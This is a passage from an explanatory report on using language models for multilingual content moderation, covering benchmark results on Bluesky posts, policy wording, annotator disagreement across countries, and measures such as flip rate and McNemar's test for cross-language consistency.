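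OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every post is also slow and expensive. In some areas OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to review. This is risky on a multilingual platform, because a post in Bengali that the small classifier misses is never checked against the written policy.

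### ModerationBench: what detailed rules add

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026) introduced ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. It contains 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, 1,000 similar posts that the service had not labelled, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post using Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of the remaining disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 83.7% of the labelled ones, 34.6% of the similar ones and none of the organisations' posts.

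The researchers divided the policy into three parts, which contained 177 rules in total. The labels and their short definitions were 242 words long. The reasons, from Bluesky's community guidelines, were 1,574 words long, and the detailed rules on scope and exceptions were 1,198. Each model judged the posts with the labels alone, with the labels and one other part, and with all three parts.

The main measure was again F1. Its two parts are precision (P), the share of flags that are correct, and recall (R), the share of violations caught:

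F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Bluesky's own service wrongly flagged none of the random posts, so its precision was 1, but it caught only 12% of the violations and its F1 was 0.22.

Given only the labels, models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. The table shows results with the full policy.

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, similar unlabelled posts |
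|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

Bluesky's score in the last column had to be zero because the researchers chose posts that its service had left unlabelled. All the systems scored about 0.92 on the posts Bluesky had labelled, and none flagged any of the organisations' posts. The random sample contained only about 27 violations, so a few posts could change the ranking. Even the best model was wrong in almost half of its flags in that sample, so a platform that acted on them automatically would wrongly remove many posts.

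Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers used a language model to help write most of the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. These rules describe nudity and gore at length, but the prompt had only short notes on intolerance, rudeness and threats, where local meaning matters most. One note was to pay careful attention to cultural context and language nuances, which does not help a model that has never learned what a slogan means.

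After each decision on the posts Bluesky had labelled, the researchers asked the model to quote the parts of the policy that supported it. Between them, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 never cited 40.1% of the rules. They did not necessarily overlook these rules, since the guidelines also cover matters such as spam and copyright, which were not among the labels in this set. The correlation between how often each model cited the various rules was 0.82 when they chose the same label and 0.58 when they chose different ones. In disputes over whether a post was rude, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions to it. A policy that states whether the definition or the exceptions take priority could settle some of these disputes. However, the models gave the quotations after making their decisions, so the quotations may be justifications rather than causes.

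The researchers also tried replacing the reasons and detailed rules with ten past decisions for each label. Gemini's F1 on the random posts was almost the same, at 0.59, but labelling cost 2.7 times as much, and Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times more slowly. Typical examples of each label worked better than the examples most similar to the post under review; the similar examples led models to flag too many posts. A platform will usually do better with detailed rules and a few examples than with examples alone.

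The paper's main text does not identify the posts' languages or give results by language. The random posts came from Bluesky's worldwide stream, so they may include several languages, but the scores cannot show whether detailed rules help equally in each.

### Reclaimed slurs: when a definition is not enough

Some communities have reclaimed slurs used against them, so the same word can express pride or contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether explaining this to models improves their decisions. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that its author belonged to the community.

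Chance and Chang tested four general models, four moderation models and Perspective API, an older moderation service. Their agreement with the community's labels ranged from slightly below chance to a Cohen's kappa of 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where almost every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

They then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of the systems that accepted them. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation models but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' stated reasons changed more consistently. Models began to use words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and often used the vocabulary of reclamation even when they labelled a post derogatory. Their stated reasons also lost much of the language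 that had distinguished one community's use of a slur from another's.

ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, had the largest gain. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed use is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell on average by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from flagging less in general, which increases the risk of missed violations.

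The models are old, and newer ones may use definitions better. The posts are all in English, so the cultural differences are between communities that share a language, and the study does not test consistency across languages. It does show that a more convincing explanation is not evidence of a better decision. It also shows that defining a term by who is speaking has limits, because the model needs some evidence that the author belongs to the relevant community, and a short post may contain none.

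### Which language to write the policy in

A platform can give the model one policy in English for every post, or translate the policy into the language of the content. A translation might make it easier to match the rule to local expressions. But every translation can diverge from the original, as the Quechua moderators found with rules that reached them through Spanish.

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, written for Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and Nissani compared English and Farsi versions of a policy. Guardrails are systems that check a chatbot's input or output against a policy. Three chatbots answered 30 questions in both English and Farsi. The questions were ones that asylum seekers or asylum officers might ask. Three guardrails scored every answer under both versions of the policy, and a Farsi-speaking researcher also scored the answers.

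Since the two policies had the same meaning, each answer should have received about the same score under both. Scores from Glider, a guardrail that rates answers from 0 to 4, differed by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano gave only a pass or fail, and its verdict differed in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge's scores differed by two points or more in at most 3.3% of cases, but it gave nearly everything a high score, so its stability may reflect leniency.

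Glider's average scores were closer to the human scores under the English policy in five of six comparisons, but GPT-5-nano sometimes did better with the Farsi policy. For example, GPT-5-nano failed 11 of one chatbot's 30 English answers under the English policy and three under the Farsi policy, while the researcher failed none. Both guardrails invented details more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

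This test of chatbot answers was small, with one human annotator and only one run for two of the guardrails. It cannot settle which policy language is best, but it shows that a platform should not assume the choice is harmless. A reasonable default is to keep one authoritative policy in the language its writers know best, and to quote local phrases in their original script with an explanation. The platform can then run a translated version on the same posts and have speakers of that language review the decisions that differ. Pakzad and Nissani also recommend adding examples in each language and requiring the guardrail to flag uncertainty when the context is ambiguous.

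### Training models to follow the text

Careful wording has little effect if a model keeps applying the harm categories it was trained on instead of the written policy. In the Bluesky test, Llama Guard 4, a guard model trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts when using its own categories. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 to only 0.24. The general model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

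CoPE's developers made such habits useless during training. For each subject, such as hate speech, they wrote five policies ranging from permissive to strict. For some subjects they made several variants of each policy, for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups. The same post could violate one policy and comply with another, so the model could succeed only by using the policy's text. This method requires policies clear enough for independent readers to reach the same answer, which rules out many culturally ambiguous questions. They also trained and tested CoPE entirely in English.

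Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, used a similar contrast to train Mistral's model of the same name. They turned moderation into yes-or-no questions and paired the same text with different questions. For instance, a text urging someone to set fire to a house should get a "yes" for violence and a "no" for a related category that it does not fit. On a test with categories that differed from those in training, the 3-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

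Shieldstral did far worse on real posts. In the Bluesky test, it flagged 34% of the random posts, although only 2.7% were violations, and its F1 was 0.13. Its own benchmark consisted of artificial pairs in which violations were common. In the Bluesky test, it also had to answer ten questions about each post, and a single "yes" flagged the post. Telling similar harms apart and leaving ordinary posts alone are different skills, so a platform needs to test both.

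NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator accepts custom policies and was trained in 12 languages. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, 2026) report that it averaged an F1 of 0.85 on two tests of following supplied policies, against 0.83 for the best competing model. Having Nemotron write out its reasoning left the average at 0.85 and made it slower, so they recommend reasoning mainly for audits and policy review. They measured policy-following and multilingual performance on separate benchmarks, so a model could do well on both and still follow a custom policy less faithfully in Hindi than in English.

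### Rewriting the slogan rule

The original rule was a single line: "Remove calls for violence against a person." A version for a model might read:

1. Choose one label: REMOVE, ALLOW or UNCLEAR.
2. REMOVE a post that urges others to kill or physically injure a real person, or offers a reward for doing so.
3. Read each phrase as speakers of its language ordinarily use it in that situation, even if its literal translation means something else.
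4. ALLOW a slogan that the local notes list as an expression of political opposition. ALLOW posts that report or condemn someone else's call for violence.
5. A listed slogan loses this protection if the author adds a weapon, the target's location or a time for an attack, or if the notes list the target as facing a current threat to their life. REMOVE the post in these cases.
6. Choose UNCLEAR if the decision depends on the meaning of a phrase and neither the post nor the notes settle it.
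7. Return the label and the number of the clause that decided the case.

The local note would give the slogan in its original script, its literal and customary meanings, and the note's owner and review date. Three examples could follow. The slogan above a photograph of a peaceful march is labeled ALLOW. The same slogan with the ruler's route for tomorrow and a request to bring guns is labeled REMOVE. A new chant that is built on a local word for slaughter and does not appear in the notes is labeled UNCLEAR.

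This draft replaces guesses about intent with signs a model can detect, and clause 5 settles whether the exception or the violation takes priority. The platform would still have to test the draft with a reworded copy, a translation and real posts in each language. Most of those posts should be harmless, so that the test reveals wrongful removals.

The new wording also changes the rule. Under the original, the relatives of the official killed by a mob could argue that chanting for a death is a call for violence, whatever the protesters mean by it. Clauses 3 and 4 rule out that argument. The platform may have good reasons for this, but it should make the decision openly, after hearing from people on both sides, rather than as a side effect of making the text easier for a model to follow.

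## Getting reference decisions from people who disagree

Suppose the platform tests its rewritten slogan rule on pairs of matching posts, one in English and one in the local language. The model can make the same decision on both posts and be wrong both times. If its decisions differ, the platform can't tell from the pair alone which one is wrong, or whether the posts really matched. People who know the language and the policy have to settle these questions. Their decision on a test case is the reference decision, and the platform scores the model against it.

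People disagree about such cases too, so the platform also has to find out whether a disagreement comes from the policy or the people.

### What a majority vote can hide

The usual way to handle disagreement is to collect several labels for each post and keep the most common one. For example, 25 annotators might label a post, five in each of five countries. In each of four countries, four annotators would allow the post and one would remove it. In the fifth, all five would remove it. The combined vote is 16 to 9, so the dataset records "allow". A model that removes the post is then marked wrong in every country, including the one where all the annotators would remove it.

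A separate majority vote in each country reveals this split, but a three-to-two result still looks the same as a unanimous one. The platform should therefore keep every individual label along with the annotator's country.

### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is, because people who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

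α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For a yes-or-no label, Dₒ is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone paired all the labels in the dataset at random. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

If half of all labels are "hateful", two randomly chosen labels differ about 50% of the time. If two annotators differ on 30% of posts, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40. When a label is rare, alpha can be low even if annotators seldom disagree. If only 2% of labels are "scam", two randomly chosen labels differ about 3.9% of the time, so annotators who differ on 3% of posts have an alpha of 0.23.

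Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues found this pattern in real data in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Native speakers labelled tweets in eight languages. Their raw agreement on which tweets were scams exceeded 97%, but their average Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to alpha, was 0.25.

Weak agreement between human labelers can also distort comparisons between languages. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), two native speakers in each country judged whether videos were harmful. Their kappa was 0.42 for French, 0.48 for Swedish and 0.65 for Italian. A Gemini model's agreement with the final human labels was 0.29, 0.36 and 0.46, respectively. In each language, the model's score was about 70% of the agreement between the two people, and the researchers attribute its lower French score mainly to the weaker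 French labels. The French videos may also have been harder for everyone to judge.

### The same posts in five countries

Two datasets show how labels differ when people in several countries judge the same material. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built CREHate from 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing, mostly American collection and gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, using terms suggested by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five annotators from each of those countries and the United States labelled each post as hate or non-hate.

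Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) did something similar with memes in *Multi³Hate*. They machine-translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations. At least five people in each of five countries judged the version in their own language. In both studies, the majority in each country determined that country's label.

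| | CREHate | Multi³Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | China, Germany, India, Mexico, United States |
| Items on which all five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Highest agreement between two countries | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (United States and Germany) |
| Lowest agreement between two countries | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (United States and India) |
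| Average agreement between two random groups | 81% | 79% |
| Alpha within each country | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.47 |

Chinese annotators called about 63% of the memes hateful, and American annotators 51%. The countries agreed least on memes about transgender people. Two countries agreed on 61% of these memes on average, but the United States and China agreed on only 42%.

Some of this disagreement would exist within a single country. With an alpha of about 0.4 inside a country, the majority label from five people is unreliable, and another five might choose differently. To measure this, both research teams repeatedly drew two random groups of five annotators from all the countries combined. These groups disagreed on about a fifth of the items. The average pair of countries disagreed only slightly more, by about 2 percentage points in CREHate and 5 in Multi³Hate. For some pairs, such as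 Singapore and South Africa, the gap was much larger than chance could explain. The random groups also mixed nationalities, so the comparison probably understates the effect of country.

Two of the CREHate researchers examined 400 posts on which countries had disagreed and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective factors such as personal bias on a divisive topic. Other posts lacked necessary context. For example, a joke about married men in Singapore after the repeal of "377A" means little to a reader who does not know that 377A was a law against sex between men.

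Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between the two countries. Differences in social norms and in sensitivity about minorities accounted for 53.6% of the explanations. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Translation errors accounted for 5.2%, and ambiguity for the rest.

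Some of these differences concern knowledge more than values. Only the German annotators considered a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which set off a dispute over Germany's refugee policy. An annotator in Mexico may not have known what the caption implied, and might have agreed with the Germans if given that background.

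### Offensiveness and severity in more countries

A much larger dataset suggests that individuals differ more than countries do. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found English comments. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of the roughly 4,500 comments. Ratings differed most between regions for comments that named a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people.

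*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same data, found that average offensiveness ratings were highest in Arab countries and lowest in Oceania and the region around China. But differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, against 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. These figures mainly reflect how harshly people rate in general, so they might barely change if raters in one country objected strongly to a few comments and accepted the rest.

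Half of the participants received a one-sentence definition of "extremely offensive" language. Regional differences persisted in this group but were somewhat smaller. Participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment, and the researchers set those answers aside. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this option about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. North Americans probably did not understand the English comments less well, so some participants elsewhere may have guessed instead of admitting that they were unsure.

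People in different countries also rank harms differently. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content. For each of 33 randomly chosen kinds, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Countries agreed most about the harms ranked highest and lowest overall. The largest disagreement was over marijuana sales, which ranked high in Vietnam and Indonesia but low in Brazil and the United States.

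Jiang and colleagues see their results as evidence against governing all users by one set of rules. Davani and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a group's tendency to find more content offensive does not necessarily mean it needs a different moderation policy. The survey can help decide what a rule should say and which violations to handle first, but it doesn't show that people would apply the rule differently. A Brazilian who would impose a small fine for selling marijuana and an Indonesian who would impose a large one can both recognise an offer to sell it.

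### Asking for a view or asking about the rule

The wording of the question largely determines what annotators' disagreement means. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two methods. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, so their disagreement is evidence of what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is inadequate.

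To show the difference, they asked 60 people in Britain to label the same 200 tweets, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The participants worked in three groups of 20, each with its own instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
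| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines produced far more agreement, while a short definition produced no more agreement than asking people for their opinions. People given the short definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as people asked for their opinions, which suggests that they were relying on their own opinions too.

In their cross-cultural studies, Davani and colleagues asked people how offensive they found each comment, and Jiang and colleagues asked people how severely they would punish a harm. The annotators for CREHate and Multi³Hate received a United Nations definition of hate speech and some examples, but no detailed rules on exceptions and borderline cases, so their task was closer to giving an opinion than to enforcing a platform's policy. These studies are good evidence that norms differ between countries, but they do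 not show that trained people in those countries would apply one detailed policy differently.

### When people apply the same policy

Few studies have asked people from several countries to apply the same detailed policy. In the largest, Tonneau and colleagues hired 36 annotators to label 540,000 tweets. Teams of three used one codebook, based on Twitter's hateful conduct policy, to classify each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral. Eight teams covered one language each, and four covered English tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.

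Agreement within the language teams ranged from a kappa of 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The general English team reached 0.42, while the four national teams working in English ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. Tonneau and colleagues had tried to include people from different countries or regions in each language team, so mixed backgrounds may have lowered agreement. But the teams also had different tweets, which complicates every comparison in the study. The Spanish tweets, for example, may have been harder to label, or the codebook may have fitted them less well.

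The lead researcher also reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful, and corrected the label where necessary. This probably made the final labels more uniform, but it also let one person's reading of the policy influence the results in every language.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* collected both kinds of judgement on 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten annotators judged each post, from a pool of 106 recruited from several Arab countries. They first checked the post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, then said whether they personally thought it should be removed. They did not know that the posts came from Facebook.

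| Question | Answered yes | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post violate the rules? | 40.6% | 0.52 |
| Should it be removed, in your own opinion? | 28.8% | 0.37 |

The annotators could evidently separate what the rules prohibited from what they would personally remove, since they found violations in posts they would have kept. They also agreed more about the rules than about their own preferences.

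Nonetheless, the study cannot show how many of Facebook's removals were mistakes. The summary described each rule in about a sentence, and the one against praising terrorists did not list the people and groups Facebook had designated. One deleted post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. None of the ten annotators personally thought it should be removed, but whether it broke Facebook's rule depended on details the summary left out. The study also covers only one language, so it cannot compare how speakers of different languages apply the rules.

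A platform that wants to know whether its policy works equally well everywhere needs trained teams in different countries to apply the full text to matching cases. Such studies are even rarer, so the platform will probably have to collect the decisions itself.

### A procedure for reference decisions

The following procedure combines the two kinds of question.

1. Write the cases in each language. The platform describes each case by what matters under the policy, for example "an opposition slogan that literally wishes death on a ruler, above a photograph of a peaceful march". Native speakers then write a natural post that fits. This allows for idioms and wordplay, which Bui and colleagues had to exclude because they translate badly. People who know both languages check that the posts match.

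2. Train local annotators on the full policy. Their first attempts may be poor even with good instructions. For *PAM* (2025), a project that trained moderation filters on custom policies, experienced annotators received the policy, a scoring guide and ten worked examples. In a pilot with 20 cases, some still confused the general quality of a chatbot's reply with whether it complied with the policy. The team should include people from different sides of local disputes, since individuals in one country differ so much.

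3. Ask what the policy requires. The annotators choose "remove", "allow" or "unsettled" and cite the clause that decided the case. "Unsettled" means that the policy gives no answer even to someone who understands the post. They also need a way to say that they do not understand it, so that they don't have to guess.

4. Ask for their own view. After finishing all the policy questions, the annotators go through the cases again and say whether they would remove each post if the choice were theirs. Keeping the two rounds apart should make it easier not to mix the answers.

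5. Record a reason for every split. The annotators discuss the case and note whether someone lacked local knowledge, misapplied the policy or read an unclear clause differently, or whether the policy simply does not cover the case. The platform keeps the labels from before the discussion, in case a confident speaker persuades the others.

6. Issue a reference decision only where the policy supports one. The remaining cases keep the label "unsettled".

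Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested how well remedies work when matched to the reason people's ratings differ. They had people rate the toxicity of online comments with a tool that measured each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. For the most ambiguous tenth of comments, adding context reduced uncertainty by 25.7%. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines from a group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2%. But adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because people who understood a comment better could object to it more confidently.

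Discussion can also improve the policy. The two annotators for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* initially disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random Bluesky posts. They resolved 21 by talking them through, and clarified the guidelines in the process. A third annotator decided the other ten and all 283 disagreements in the remaining sets. Most of the disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats. A tie-breaker is quick, but it gives a firm label even to any post that the policy does not settle.

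The procedure takes a lot of work. The annotators for PAM spent about five minutes on each item. At that rate, ten people would need a combined 83 hours or so to answer the policy question for 100 cases, not counting the time to give their own views or discuss the cases. Short posts should take less time than the chatbot replies in that project.

### One hundred invented cases

Suppose the platform applies this procedure to the rewritten slogan rule in two countries with different languages. Protesters in Country A use the slogan. Writers in each country produce 100 matching posts, and five trained annotators per country judge the version in their own language. The platform counts the teams as agreeing on a case if at least four people in each country give the same answer. It counts every other case as a split, even if the annotators in only one country are divided.

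| | Own views agree | Own views split |
|---|---|---|
| Policy answers agree | 62 | 18 |
| Policy answers split | 8 | 12 |

A survey of opinions alone would have shown disagreement on 30 cases, but the two teams applied the policy the same way in 18 of them. One of these is the slogan above a photograph of a peaceful march, together with its equivalent in Country B. Both teams allow it under the exception for listed slogans, although most annotators in Country B would personally take it down. Because the rule is clear, the platform can use "allow" as the reference decision in both languages. People in Country B may still object to the rule, which is a matter for the policy team.

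The 8 cases in the opposite corner show a different problem. In one, a user repeats a militia leader's call to kill a judge and adds a thumbs-up. Nearly everyone in both countries would remove the post, but the team in Country A treats the thumbs-up as urging the killing, while the team in Country B applies the exception for posts that report someone else's call for violence. Different norms cannot easily explain this split, since the annotators want the same result, so the exception needs clearer wording.

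In the last 12 cases, the teams disagree on both questions, and the numbers alone do not show why. In one case, a post demands that the courts execute a named murderer. Country A has the death penalty, and its annotators see the post as an ordinary political opinion. Country B has abolished it, and four of its five annotators would remove the post as a call to kill a real person. The rule bans urging others to kill but does not mention lawful executions, so the countries' different norms can affect the decision.

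The recorded reasons for the 20 policy splits might look like this:

| Reason for the split | Own views agree | Own views split | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone lacked local knowledge | 2 | 4 | Add the facts to the local notes and label again |
| Someone misapplied a clear rule | 1 | 3 | Retrain and label again |
| A clause has two reasonable readings | 5 | 2 | Ask the policy team to clarify it |
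| The policy does not cover the case | 0 | 3 | Label it "unsettled" |

Suppose new labels settle the ten cases in the first two rows, and the policy team clarifies the wording for five of the seven in the third. The platform then has 95 reference decisions and five unsettled cases. Annotators must recheck any other cases the new wording affects, and the model must receive the revised policy before the test.

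A simple majority vote would have hidden much of this disagreement. On the execution post, all five annotators in Country A and one in Country B chose "allow", so the combined vote was six to four for allowing it. The platform would then have recorded a removal in either language as the model's mistake, even though the policy did not specify what to do.

The second question is an imperfect test. An annotator may unconsciously interpret an unclear clause to suit a personal view, or two countries may share a view and still misapply the rule for unrelated reasons. With only five people per country, one unusual annotator can turn a four-to-one agreement into a split. The platform should therefore use the table to decide which cases to investigate and the recorded reasons to decide what to change.

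The platform should also keep the five unsettled cases. Deleting them, as Zhao and colleagues did with the disputed items in BabelSafe, would leave out posts that real users will write. It can report the model's decisions on these cases separately, without counting them as right or wrong. If the policy team later decides how to treat calls for lawful executions, the annotators can label that post again and add it to the scored cases.

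## Measuring consistency across languages

Once the platform has reference decisions, it can run the model on the same cases in every language. It could start by comparing averages, such as the share of posts the model removes in each language, though these can match even when the model decides individual cases differently across languages.

In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots about 15,000 risky prompts in each of five European languages and had a guard model label every reply safe or unsafe. Two older models, GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, both gave safe replies about 97.8% of the time, averaged over the five languages. GPT-4o's replies received the same label in all five languages on 95.5% of prompts, but QwQ's did so on only 89.4%, which is roughly what we would expect if its failures in each language were independent. Detecting this difference requires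 comparing each model's replies to the same prompt across languages.

### Building matched cases

Native speakers have already written matched cases for the reference decisions, working from a shared description instead of a literal translation. To measure consistency, it helps to pair each violation with a similar but harmless message. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend pairs that share as much wording as possible but differ in what the message does. For example, the same slogan might appear above a peaceful march in one post and with the ruler's route and a request for guns in the other. They also recommend including violations that contain no offensive words, posts that mix languages, and posts in an unusual script, such as Hindi in Latin letters.

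Translated tests can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, machine-translated 362 English items into seven languages. Each item contrasted a stereotyped sentence with a counter-stereotyped one. In 37 translations the contrast disappeared, usually because it depended on a pronoun's gender, which the target language does not express. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translated pairs of chatbot answers and told the translating model to keep every mistake, because correcting the weaker answer would have changed the correct verdict.

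Each case also needs an identifier that is the same in every language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) describes a multilingual dataset that listed its items in a different order in each language, so matching them by row number would have paired only half of them correctly.

### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of matched cases on which the decision changes with the language. In a hypothetical test, the model judges 500 matched cases in languages A and B. Each case has a settled reference decision, and the model always answers REMOVE or ALLOW.

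| | Removes B's version | Allows B's version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes A's version | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Allows A's version | 15 | 380 | 395 |
| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

If b is the number of cases in which the model removes only A's version, c the number in which it removes only B's, and N the total, then:

F = (b + c) / N = (45 + 15) / 500 = 12%

The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, runs from about 9% to 15%.

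The flip rate does not show whether the model is stricter in one language. McNemar's test does, using only the cases that flipped:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 15)² / 60 = 15

If the model were equally strict in both languages, the 60 flips would split roughly evenly, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 15 or more would occur about once in 10,000 tests, so the model is stricter in A. With 30 flips in each direction, the flip rate would still be 12%, but the statistic would be zero. An exact version of the test is safer when there are few flips.

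Yin found flips of this size when four models judged which of two chatbot answers followed an instruction better, first in English and then in Chinese or a mixture of the two languages. Their verdicts changed in 10.7% to 14.4% of comparisons, and all four models were most accurate in English. Excluding 19 items with suspect translations barely changed the range.

A flip rate depends heavily on which cases are in the test. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Gemma 4 made the same decision on 95% of random Bluesky posts, and Qwen3.5 on 96%, regardless of how detailed the policy was. Nearly all those posts were harmless, and a model is unlikely to change its decision on an easy post. A platform could therefore lower its flip rate just by adding harmless posts to the test.

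The rate also does not show whether a difference comes from the language of the input or the language the model reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and told them to reason in either the same language or the other one. On dilemmas from Reddit, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of harsh verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5. A platform should therefore fix the language its model reasons in, or test more than one.

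In the same experiment, a small average change concealed many individual flips. Claude Sonnet 4's share of harsh verdicts moved by less than 3 percentage points on average, but its flip rate reached 19%. Li and colleagues used 21% as the line between low and high flip rates only because it was the median in their sample. They advise users to set their own threshold based on the task and the risk.

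### Four languages, 48 Swiss votes

Switzerland publishes an official booklet on each federal referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so researchers can use the booklets as matched texts. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the short summaries of 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. He counted the referendums on which a model gave the same answer in all four languages.

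| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
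| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer between languages on only one referendum, and Mistral on half of them. In McNemar tests on each pair of languages, only Llama and Mistral showed significant differences, and Llama's always involved Italian. DeepSeek gave inconsistent answers on almost a fifth of the referendums without clearly favouring yes in any language.

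Refusals can distort the consistency measure. Barmettler left them out of the comparison, so a model that answered in three languages and refused in the fourth could still count as consistent. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and its 82% yes rate is based on about 28 answers. If its refusals counted as no, the rate would be about 48%.

Software that misreads answers can create a similar problem. Mukherjee and colleagues traced one model's apparent failure in other languages to the code that extracted its answers. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the model's measured accuracy 26-fold, but its accuracy on the answers the code could read barely changed. A platform should first count refusals and unreadable answers separately for each language.

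The Swiss study measures only consistency, since a referendum has no correct answer to compare answers with. The study also does not measure how often each model changes its answer when asked again in the same language.

### Subtracting ordinary variation

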